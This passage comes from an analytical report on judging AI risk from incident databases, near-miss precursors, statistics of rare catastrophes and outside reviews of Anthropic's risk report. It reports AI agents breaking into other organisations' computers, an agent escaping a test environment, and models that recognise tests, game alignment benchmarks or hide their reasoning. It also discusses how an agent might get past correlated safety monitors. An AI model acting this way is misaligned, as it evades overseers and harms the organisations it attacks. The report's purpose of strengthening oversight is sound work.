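| Turning points in the collision reports that also appear in the AIID | 2 of 5 |

The correlation was 0.123, so the AIID accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the monthly variation in collisions. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation, since shifting the data by up to six months never produced a statistically significant one. Cohen's kappa was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, barely above the zero expected by chance.

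Cruise's record shows how badly news reports can mislead. After one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company suspended operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But measured risk in the AIID rose over the following months because news coverage had increased.

Abraham and colleagues give the overlapping period in their comparison as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The percentages fit the longer period, because 13 of 85 is 15.3 per cent and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure. The dates may be wrong, or the comparison may include 11 months without AIID data. Even without those 11 months, agreement was at most 13 of 74 months, or 18 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

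The phase test's kappa of 0.062 also understates how well the two series agreed. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, a phase that never occurred in the collision reports, so the two series could not agree in those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39, which is still weak but better than the eight or so expected by chance.

Small monthly counts explain part of the low correlation. California had nine or ten collisions a month, and the AIID usually recorded one incident or none. Even if the AIID's editors had recorded one in 15 collisions at random, the correlation would be only about 0.4, assuming monthly collisions had a standard deviation of 5.

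The two sources also cover different events. The AIID's category included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The California reports include many collisions that no newspaper would cover. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract data from 970 of these reports and found that rear-end crashes were the largest group, with 266.

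The two shared turning points, February 2021 and November 2024, may be a coincidence rather than evidence in the AIID's favour. All the turning points in both series fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software apparently tested only every fifth month. With so few possible dates, three turning points in one series and five in the other would match at least twice by chance about a quarter of the time.

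### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people can see changes in the AIID that the statistics miss. They read the incident reports, leaving out Teslas because a human supervises them, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. They then looked for signs of fleets arriving or leaving, and picked out three dates: February 2016, when Waymo had its first recorded incident; June 2022, when a crash showed that Cruise had arrived; and October 2023, when Cruise stopped.

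This is a sensible way to read the records, and it uses facts that a monthly count leaves out. But the readers already knew what had happened to Cruise, and their study included the collision data they were trying to match. The match is also loose, since the nearest turning points in the collision reports are December 2021 and August 2023. A fairer test would give experts only the incidents known by a certain date, ask whether the situation had changed, and compare their answers with collision data they had not seen.

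Their assumption that a fleet rarely becomes more dangerous also prejudges the question a regulator most wants answered. If a software update did make a fleet more dangerous, a reader who shared that assumption would attribute the extra incidents to more driving. Adjusting for miles driven did not resolve the question either. AIID incidents per million California test miles seemed to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, but a trend that large would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time. The calculation also divided incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

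California's record is an imperfect standard. The earlier rule covered only cars operating under testing permits, so a company that moved cars to a commercial permit could report fewer collisions without becoming safer. The amount of testing has also grown. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, compared with 23.4 million over the previous four years combined (California DMV, 2026).

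The reporting rules changed again on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes monthly and quarterly reports on miles driven, braking events, system failures and vehicles that get stuck, along with collision reports that follow the federal format. The state also began to allow driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new data should make rates easier to calculate, but anyone comparing collisions before and after April 2026 will have to account for both changes.

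### The deepfake shift of March 2022

For deepfakes, there is no compulsory record to check against and no count of how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues took 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers star projects to bookmark them, as a stand-in for exposure. They added up the stars for eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, halving each star's weight every two years.

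They then built a model that predicted each month's incidents from the stars, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. Finally, they looked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and predicted incidents. The gap rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months of data, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline. They called this phase "endemic unmitigated".

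Abraham and colleagues linked the March 2022 shift to the release of two easy face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but neither was available until 2023, so they can't have caused it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 28 May 2023 as the creation date for Roop's public code repository and 17 August 2023 for FaceFusion's. The abstract of the version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the March 2022 date but doesn't mention the tools.

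The date is uncertain. It is again a multiple of five months from the start of the series, and when Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly stars lost their weight, the main break fell in either September 2021 or February 2022. They also divided the series into five periods instead of three and got a different result.

| Period | Incidents per month | Gap between actual and predicted, in standard deviations |
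|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

On this division, the large increase came in early 2023, and the adjusted figure returned almost to average in 2025, even though there were more incidents than ever. Abraham and colleagues prefer three periods because that result was stable across a wider range of settings, which is a reasonable argument. But "43 months with no return" describes the average of one long period and depends on not dividing that period.

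GitHub stars are also a poor measure of use. Someone can star a tool without running it, and someone who pays a website to make a fake nude image may never have heard of GitHub. Abraham and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it could never show more than a tenfold increase in exposure. If use grew a hundredfold, the model would wrongly count much of that growth as extra risk. The curve over time is also a problem because it removes any smooth growth in harm before the search for a shift begins.

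They also tested 22 laws, company policies and other measures. The strongest apparent success was TikTok's policy change in August 2020, after which adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations. The test compared the three months before the change with the three months after, when the AIID was recording only two or three deepfake incidents a year. One incident more or less could have changed the result, so it is little evidence that the policy worked.

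What remains is a real and very large rise in recorded deepfake incidents, from fewer than one a month to about 13. The data can't show how much of it came from wider use. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the phase study, reached a more cautious result for deepfake scams. Their method places a harm in one of four groups:

- **Escalating:** exposure and harm per use are both rising, which calls for urgent action.
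- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, so officials should keep watching.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, so those still exposed need protection.
- **Receding:** both are falling, and there may be no need for new measures.

They called deepfake scams and cyberattacks unclassifiable instead of assigning them to one of these phases. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported. For a government deciding what to fund, "unclassifiable" is more useful than a doubtful phase label because it shows which measurement is missing. Here, that could be a regular survey of how many people have received a deepfake scam call.

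### Signals in drug reports

Both methods need an analyst to name a harm before measuring it, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that theirs will not discover new ways in which AI causes harm. Drug regulators search for unexpected harms in reports that are incomplete and have no denominator by checking whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Such a pattern, called a signal, justifies an investigation but does not prove a cause.

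Suppose an agency has 60 reports about one chatbot, 12 of which concern self-harm, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 40 of which concern self-harm.

| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Other chatbots | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

The ratio of the shares is 20 / 4 = 5. If this chatbot's reports had followed the same pattern as the others, about 2.4 of them, rather than 12, would have concerned self-harm. Allowing for chance, the ratio probably lies between 2.8 and 9.

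A common rule in drug safety is to look further when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, is at least 4. This example easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 28.

The method doesn't need usage figures because it uses the chatbot's other reports instead. If only one in 100 of its users' problems reached the agency, compared with one in ten for its rivals, the ratio would still be right as long as self-harm was no more likely to be reported than other problems. In practice, self-harm is often more likely to be reported, especially after a news story. In the table below, actual self-harm is the same in every row, and only the reporting changes.

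| What happens | This chatbot | Other chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 12 of 60 | 40 of 1,000 | 5 |
| A lawsuit over a suicide prompts 30 more self-harm reports about this chatbot | 42 of 90 | 40 of 1,000 | 11.7 |
| A documentary about its rivals prompts 200 more self-harm reports about them | 12 of 60 | 240 of 1,200 | 1 |
| A data leak prompts 240 privacy complaints about this chatbot | 12 of 300 | 40 of 1,000 | 1 |

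Publicity can therefore hide a signal as well as exaggerate one. An agency can partly correct for this by recording both when an event happened and when someone reported it. If the ratio was already high among reports that arrived before the lawsuit became news, publicity about the lawsuit can't have caused that. The agency should also check whether several reports describe the same person, because a family, a lawyer and a journalist may each send one.

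A high ratio doesn't show that the chatbot is more dangerous than its rivals. The chatbot might be a companion app whose users were already lonelier, in which case other companion apps would be a better comparison. Or it might be so reliable in other ways that people have little else to complain about. Conversely, a chatbot that caused twice as much of every kind of harm would have a ratio of about 1 for each kind, so the method would miss it.

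Ratios based on very small numbers need adjusting. If an agency expects 0.1 reports of some harm and receives one, the ratio is 10, although a single odd report proves little. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, adds a half to both numbers, which gives 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5. The adjustment has much less effect on the chatbot's 12 reports. An agency that compared 50 products on 20 harms would have 1,000 ratios to examine, and without a precaution like this it would spend most of its time on false alarms.

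After a signal, somebody has to read the reports. For the 12 self-harm cases, an investigator would want to know whether each person was already in danger before the conversation, what the chatbot answered, which version it was, and whether the cases had something in common, such as very long conversations. The investigator could answer most of these questions from the company's logs. If the cases began just after an update, the company could test the old and new versions on the same conversations.

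An agency can't calculate a ratio for a harm that has no category. If its form has boxes for self-harm, fraud and privacy, the first reports of a new problem will probably be scattered among them or end up under "other". The agency should keep the descriptions people write in their own words and have someone regularly read the reports filed under "other". Language models could help by grouping similar descriptions, but a person would still have to decide whether a group was a new harm or just a new way of describing an old one.

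### What records show without a reliable total

One well-documented case can prove that a harm can happen, and a modest collection of cases can show how it happens, even if the collection is badly unrepresentative. Hoffmann (2025) used AIID records in this way in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for CSET. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in detail, then checked them on 200 incidents chosen at random.

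| Mechanism | How harm occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer intends it | An app that makes fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary tool to harmful ends | Users of the forum 4chan making celebrities' cloned voices say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | A hacker altering a hospital's dosing software |
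| AI failure | The system makes an error or is biased | The dosing software suggesting ten times too much insulin |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system together fail to prevent harm | Police arresting someone on the strength of a face match |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has unintended effects | Scheduling software that fills every shift but leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

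The examples of an attack, a failure and integration harm are hypothetical. The categories matter because each calls for a different remedy. More accurate software would reduce errors, for example, but would not help staff whose hours the software has made unpredictable. Hoffmann admits that the boundaries between categories are unclear, since an attack may be a way of misusing a system, and outsiders often can't tell what a developer intended.

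The check on 200 random incidents was a good idea, but it could miss rare mechanisms. A mechanism behind one record in 100 would have about a 13 per cent chance of being absent from such a sample. Mechanisms that journalists don't notice might not be in the database at all, and Hoffmann suspects integration harm is underrepresented for this reason.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to a model's capability. The records prove that simple, single-purpose systems can cause serious harm, which a law covering only the most capable models would miss. But a collection of news stories can't establish how strong the connection is, because that depends on proportions. The report also dates from October 2025, and in the following year agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which would have been much harder for less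 capable models.

### Who gets hurt and who answers for it

Incident records can also show what happens after a harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a March 2025 copy of the AIID. They sorted victims into eight overlapping groups, including users, employees, organisations and members of the public who had no way to opt out. They also looked for official responses, meaning public acknowledgements by the companies or people allegedly responsible.

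Only 48 incidents, or 5 per cent, had a tagged response. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and the share among incidents added since then was only slightly higher, at 5.8 per cent. Some companies may have responded in places the editors didn't see, so the true share is probably higher.

Richards and colleagues didn't find that clearly identifiable companies were more likely to answer for a harm. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people seemed to create the strongest demand for new laws. These are different kinds of reaction, though. An unknown person can hardly issue a public statement, and a legislature may act precisely because there is nobody to hold responsible.

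They also found tentative signs that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. With 48 cases divided among several kinds of victim, a few more responses could reverse this. The finding is best treated as a reason to examine how companies handle complaints from individuals. A regulator could do that by asking ten companies for their complaint files, without knowing how many AI incidents happened that year.

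### Four crash reports and an investigation

In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM for deaths and found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles. Most involved Teslas, but it was often unclear whether the car's Autopilot software was on. Tuovinen warns that accident counts are a poor measure of safety because some makes are much more common than others. The incidents still helped prompt the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving.

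Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four such reports. In each case, Full Self-Driving was on and the car had entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian.

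Four crashes among 2.4 million cars would not have stood out in any annual total. They also couldn't support a comparison with other manufacturers, partly because Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, so Tesla learns of crashes that a rival might miss. NHTSA could act because the reports described circumstances that suggested a specific fault. Its investigators set out to determine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had occurred, and whether Tesla had changed the software in ways that affected the problem.

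## Judging the risk of rare catastrophes

NHTSA's investigators had four crashes to study, but there are no past cases of an AI catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid that kills thousands of people. An incident database will show zero such events every year until one happens. Officials still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one, so they need to know how much they can infer about the risk from a count of zero.

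### What a clean record proves

If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. After *T* years without a catastrophe, a statistician can therefore rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, any yearly rate above

3 / *T*

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so popular chatbots have existed for about four years. If neither they nor the agents built on the same models caused a catastrophe in that time, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes is 3/4 = 0.75 a year. The record is therefore compatible with a catastrophe every 16 months on average.

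| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

These are the highest rates consistent with the record, not the most likely ones, and four years without a catastrophe are still some evidence of a lower rate. Suppose an official thinks rates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent a year are equally plausible. Four years without a catastrophe are 96 per cent likely at the lower rate and 67 per cent likely at the higher one, so the official should now favour the lower rate by about 59 to 41, a small shift from even odds.

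Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the bound. If people had a trillion conversations with chatbots over the four years, the bound is three catastrophes per trillion conversations. At 250 billion conversations a year, that is still 0.75 catastrophes a year. If use grows to a trillion conversations a year, the bound rises to three a year.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, which is unreasonable for AI over 3,000 years or even four, because developers replace their models within months. Six months of use without a catastrophe is, on its own, consistent with a rate as high as six catastrophes a year. Adding the catastrophe-free years of earlier models means assuming that the new model is no more dangerous than they were, which is usually the point in dispute.

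People can easily overlook the lesser events that might lead to a catastrophe. If a company's monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound on their rate doubles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic based its July announcement on a search of 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins by Claude models. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

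### Averages that leave out the worst loss

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 ordinary harms a year at $10,000 each, or $100 million in total, and there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a single loss of $100 billion. The expected loss from the rare event is $1 billion a year, ten times the total from ordinary harms. Yet a ten-year record has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of not containing the large loss, and anyone who judges the risk from such a record alone will think the ordinary harms are the whole problem.

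If the large loss does fall within the ten years, the recorded average is more than $10 billion a year, about ten times too high. No ten-year record can produce an average close to the true one. A record would have to cover about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of including the large loss even once.

Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. For example, in August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam in China and several others nearby. The floods, and the hunger and disease that followed, killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more than 170,000. This one disaster accounts for most of the deaths researchers attribute to hydropower worldwide. Someone comparing the safety of energy sources that July would have judged hydropower much safer than someone doing so in September.

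A count of incidents barely changes even after such a loss. In the example above, the catastrophe would raise the year's total from 10,000 to 10,001.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

When serious accidents are too rare to count, a safety manager can count minor ones and hope that the two rise and fall together. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the classic version of this idea in 1931. He estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the number of injury-free accidents at the base would reduce major injuries at the peak in proportion.

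This is reasonable when luck decides how bad an accident is. If 330 people slip on the same wet stair, most will be unhurt, some will have bruises and one may break a hip. Drying the stair prevents all of these. But nobody has been able to find the records Heinrich used, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele and other critics point out. Many severe injuries also come from hazards that rarely cause minor ones, such as high-voltage cables. Between 1992 and 2018, the recorded rate of injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell by about two-thirds, while the rate of fatal injuries at work fell by only about a third. Part of that gap may exist because employers became less likely to record minor injuries, which would be another reason not to rely on counts of them.

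The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery shows that injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. On 23 March, workers restarting a unit put far too much liquid into a distillation tower. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The year before, the refinery had reported its lowest injury rate ever. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for good control of major hazards. Those rates mostly reflected falls, cuts and strained backs, and the measures that prevent such injuries do not stop a tower from overflowing.

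The refinery did have warnings of the right kind. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had eight serious releases of flammable vapour between 1994 and 2004. The liquid had also risen too high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. These events would have affected an injury rate only if somebody got hurt.

A small incident is therefore useful for predicting a disaster if it involves the failure of something that is supposed to prevent that disaster. An agent that escapes from a test environment, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, has got through a barrier that would also have to fail in many scenarios where people lose control of AI. By contrast, an AI developer that halves the number of invented court cases in lawyers' briefs has learned almost nothing about whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

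### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating how close such an event came to disaster. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors, events in which some of the conditions for a catastrophe were present. The NRC started a programme to do this in summer 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

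The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency assesses events at nuclear plants that could have led to reactor core damage. Plants have to report certain events, and a contractor checks each report against written criteria and discards about 85 per cent of them. An NRC analyst examines the rest, where necessary with a computer model of the specific plant, which includes the probability that each important part will fail. The analyst sets whatever failed to "failed", leaves everything else at its normal probability, and calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the fault in time. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and if the event counts as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

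In a much simpler, hypothetical plant, the core is damaged only if outside power fails, both backup generators fail, and the crew can't restore power in time. Outside power fails on average 0.03 times a year, each generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, and the crew has a 10 per cent chance of being too slow.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | About 1 in 130,000 |
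| One generator broken for a month, outside power on | 0.03/12 × (0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05) × 0.1 | About 1 in 84,000 on top of the normal risk |
| Outside power fails, both generators in normal condition | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Outside power fails, one generator already broken | 0.05 × 0.1 | 1 in 200 |

The last event could end with power restored and nobody hurt, but the calculation shows that only one generator and the crew's speed prevented core damage.

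For most events, the NRC's threshold for a precursor is a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. If the chance is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the event significant and reports it to Congress. In February 1996, the Catawba 2 reactor lost its outside power during a storm, and one of its two emergency generators supplied no power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. In 2002, inspections at the Davis-Besse plant found cracks and damage in the lid of the reactor vessel, along with possible faults in the emergency cooling system. The combined chance of core damage from these problems was 6 in 1,000.

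Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For example, when one of two generators fails its monthly test, they may find that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. They then check whether the other generator was out for maintenance on any of those days. An AI company could do the same with its safeguards. If it finds that a monitoring program was broken for a month, it should check which other safeguards were off during that time.

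The method discarded all but 262 of the 63,005 events and conditions the programme covered between 1969 and 2005, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Of these 262 precursors, 26 had an estimated probability of core damage above one in a thousand. Three exceeded one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 that began when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks.

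Even precursors are misleading if people only count them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 for the decade from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, averaging roughly 67 times the risk of the other 72. The NRC therefore publishes an index that adds up the risk as well as the number of events.

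With so few important precursors, a substantial increase could go undetected, so the absence of a rising trend is weak evidence for the commission's conclusion that its oversight is working. The pattern of failures is probably more useful. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years involved emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The rise is not statistically significant over the decade, but it gives inspectors a specific type of equipment to examine.

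The results also depend on which hazards the models include. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in December 2017, and added high winds in 2020. As of 2024, most still left out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those separately. Many of the models therefore don't cover fires like the one at Browns Ferry, one of the most dangerous events in the programme's records.

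### What AI would need to copy it

To score an AI incident the same way, an analyst would need a definition of the catastrophe, a list of the safeguards that would all have to fail first, and the probability that each would fail. The analyst would also need reports detailed enough to show which safeguards had already failed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has part of the structure of the nuclear calculation. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, which roughly means that a model has harmful aims in most situations and nobody has noticed, as "very unlikely". It rates catastrophic harm from such a model as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader could multiply the chance of the initial failure by the chance that the safeguards also fail, but the answer depends heavily on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely"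 means 60 per cent, the result is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If they mean 0.1 per cent and 80 per cent, the result is 0.02 per cent, which is 40 times lower.

Developers could replace some verbal claims with measurements by staging attacks on their own safeguards. By the same rule that applies to clean records, a monitor that catches all of 300 staged attacks could still miss up to 3/300, or one in 100. If their failures were unrelated, two such monitors would together miss at most one attack in 10,000.

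That condition is hard to meet. Nuclear engineers already worry that one bad repair procedure could disable both generators. Unlike a generator, a capable agent might look for ways around the safety system, and whatever gets it past one monitor may well get it past another, especially if both are versions of the same model. If one in ten of the attacks that get past the first monitor also get past the second, the pair could miss one in 1,000. The developer would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, whereas the NRC can refine its model of a plant for decades.

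Ranking incidents by how close they came to serious harm would be useful even without reliable probabilities. For each incident, a developer could record which safeguards failed, which one stopped the agent, and how many remained. When a filter blocks an agent at the edge of the test environment, three more safeguards may have remained. An incident in which an agent reached the internet unnoticed and stopped only because its computing budget ran out should rank at the top, even if the agent did no damage, because no safeguards remained.

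### Harms that may come without warning

Precursors help in judging the risk of a catastrophe only if some occur before it. The Future Society warns in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, its account of a December 2025 expert meeting, that detecting incidents and then responding may not work for the most serious ones, however fast the detection. AI could cause great harm with little warning in at least three ways.

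Abilities can increase suddenly. Suppose an attack on a power grid takes ten steps, and an agent has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent per step it completes the attack about one time in nine, and at 95 per cent it does so 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore takes the whole attack from almost impossible to likely. An agent at the 80 per cent stage would leave many half-finished attempts, which may serve as warnings if someone is looking for them. One limitation that Anthropic's risk report lists for its own argument is that abilities or behaviour could change suddenly as models grow larger.

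A system may also behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the excess, because the software would have reduced emissions each time. Researchers found it by measuring emissions on the road.

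Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught it to game them. In Anthropic's four break-ins, by contrast, the targets were real, but the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The break-ins are therefore uncertain evidence of what Claude would do if it knew that its target was real.

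Slow, widespread damage is a different problem because there may be no event to report. Leaded petrol harmed children's brains for decades without causing an accident that anyone could have put in a database. American researchers showed how much it added to the lead in people's blood by testing a national sample between 1976 and 1980, when average lead levels fell by more than a third as sales of leaded petrol declined. If AI is gradually making junior doctors worse at diagnosis, regularly testing a random sample of them without the software would reveal the decline, even if a hospital's incident reports never did.

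Even when a harm has warning signs, they can appear too late. HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so many thousands of Americans already had the virus when doctors described the first five patients in 1981.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risks

Since counts can't settle these questions, some AI companies now let outsiders examine their reasoning. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training.

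They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a low risk matters as much as the estimate. If good safeguards keep a model harmless, a somewhat more capable model may be harmless too, but if the model is just unable to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An assessment of July's models may therefore be a poor guide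 to the following year's, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

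The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But readers would probably never learn of a vetoed review, so published reviews may be more favourable than average.

METR had much more access for its November work, including a large amount of unpublished Anthropic data. This made the assessment better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.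 But the public has to take those conclusions largely on trust, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

### Evidence to put beside the counts

An independent investigation can reveal far more about a single event than a database entry does. GovAI notes that the investigations of the 2026 break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, produced concrete lessons but were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. EU law required reports of serious incidents but no outside investigation. GovAI proposes that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing or a company's internal use. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them.

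An investigator needs evidence that no public database holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. With these, an investigator can test whether the incident came from a flaw in training or design, something in the situation (such as a web page containing malicious instructions), or an error by the agent in understanding or carrying out its task.

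Even the developer may not be able to find the cause of an incident. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, might have combined to cause this. Logs of an agent's written reasoning can help, but Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. An investigation also can begin only after an incident, and people who know the outcome tend to find the cause more obvious than it was.

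Near-miss reports give investigators more events to study, but they have the same gaps as other incident reports. Without a way to rank them, an agency may spend its time on the wrong ones. Inspections fill some of the gaps. Of the NRC's ten precursors in 2024, one came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report. But inspectors see only what a company shows them or the law lets them demand, and inspectors at an AI company may need the company's help to understand what they see.

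Testing is the only one of these methods that can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. A model's success on a test proves that the ability exists, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have performed below its ability. Reassuring test results therefore can't replace monitoring after release.

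Scenario analysis covers events that have never happened. Analysts might start with an agent that has copied itself to an outside server, work out what it would need to cause a disaster, and ask who would notice at each stage. The main value is in finding stages where nobody would notice. The main weakness is that people leave out what they don't imagine or don't take seriously. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had defences against a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that hit in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

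Probabilities attached to scenarios are also mostly opinion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups still differed by a factor of eight after months of exchanging arguments.

### The case for putting measured harms first

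Many people think risks like these should not take money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They objected to the letter's focus on hypothetical future dangers when companies were already exploiting workers and automated systems were reinforcing discrimination. Existing harms have victims who can show what happened to them, such as the families in the Dutch benefits scandal, but nobody can prove that a particular catastrophe would have occurred.

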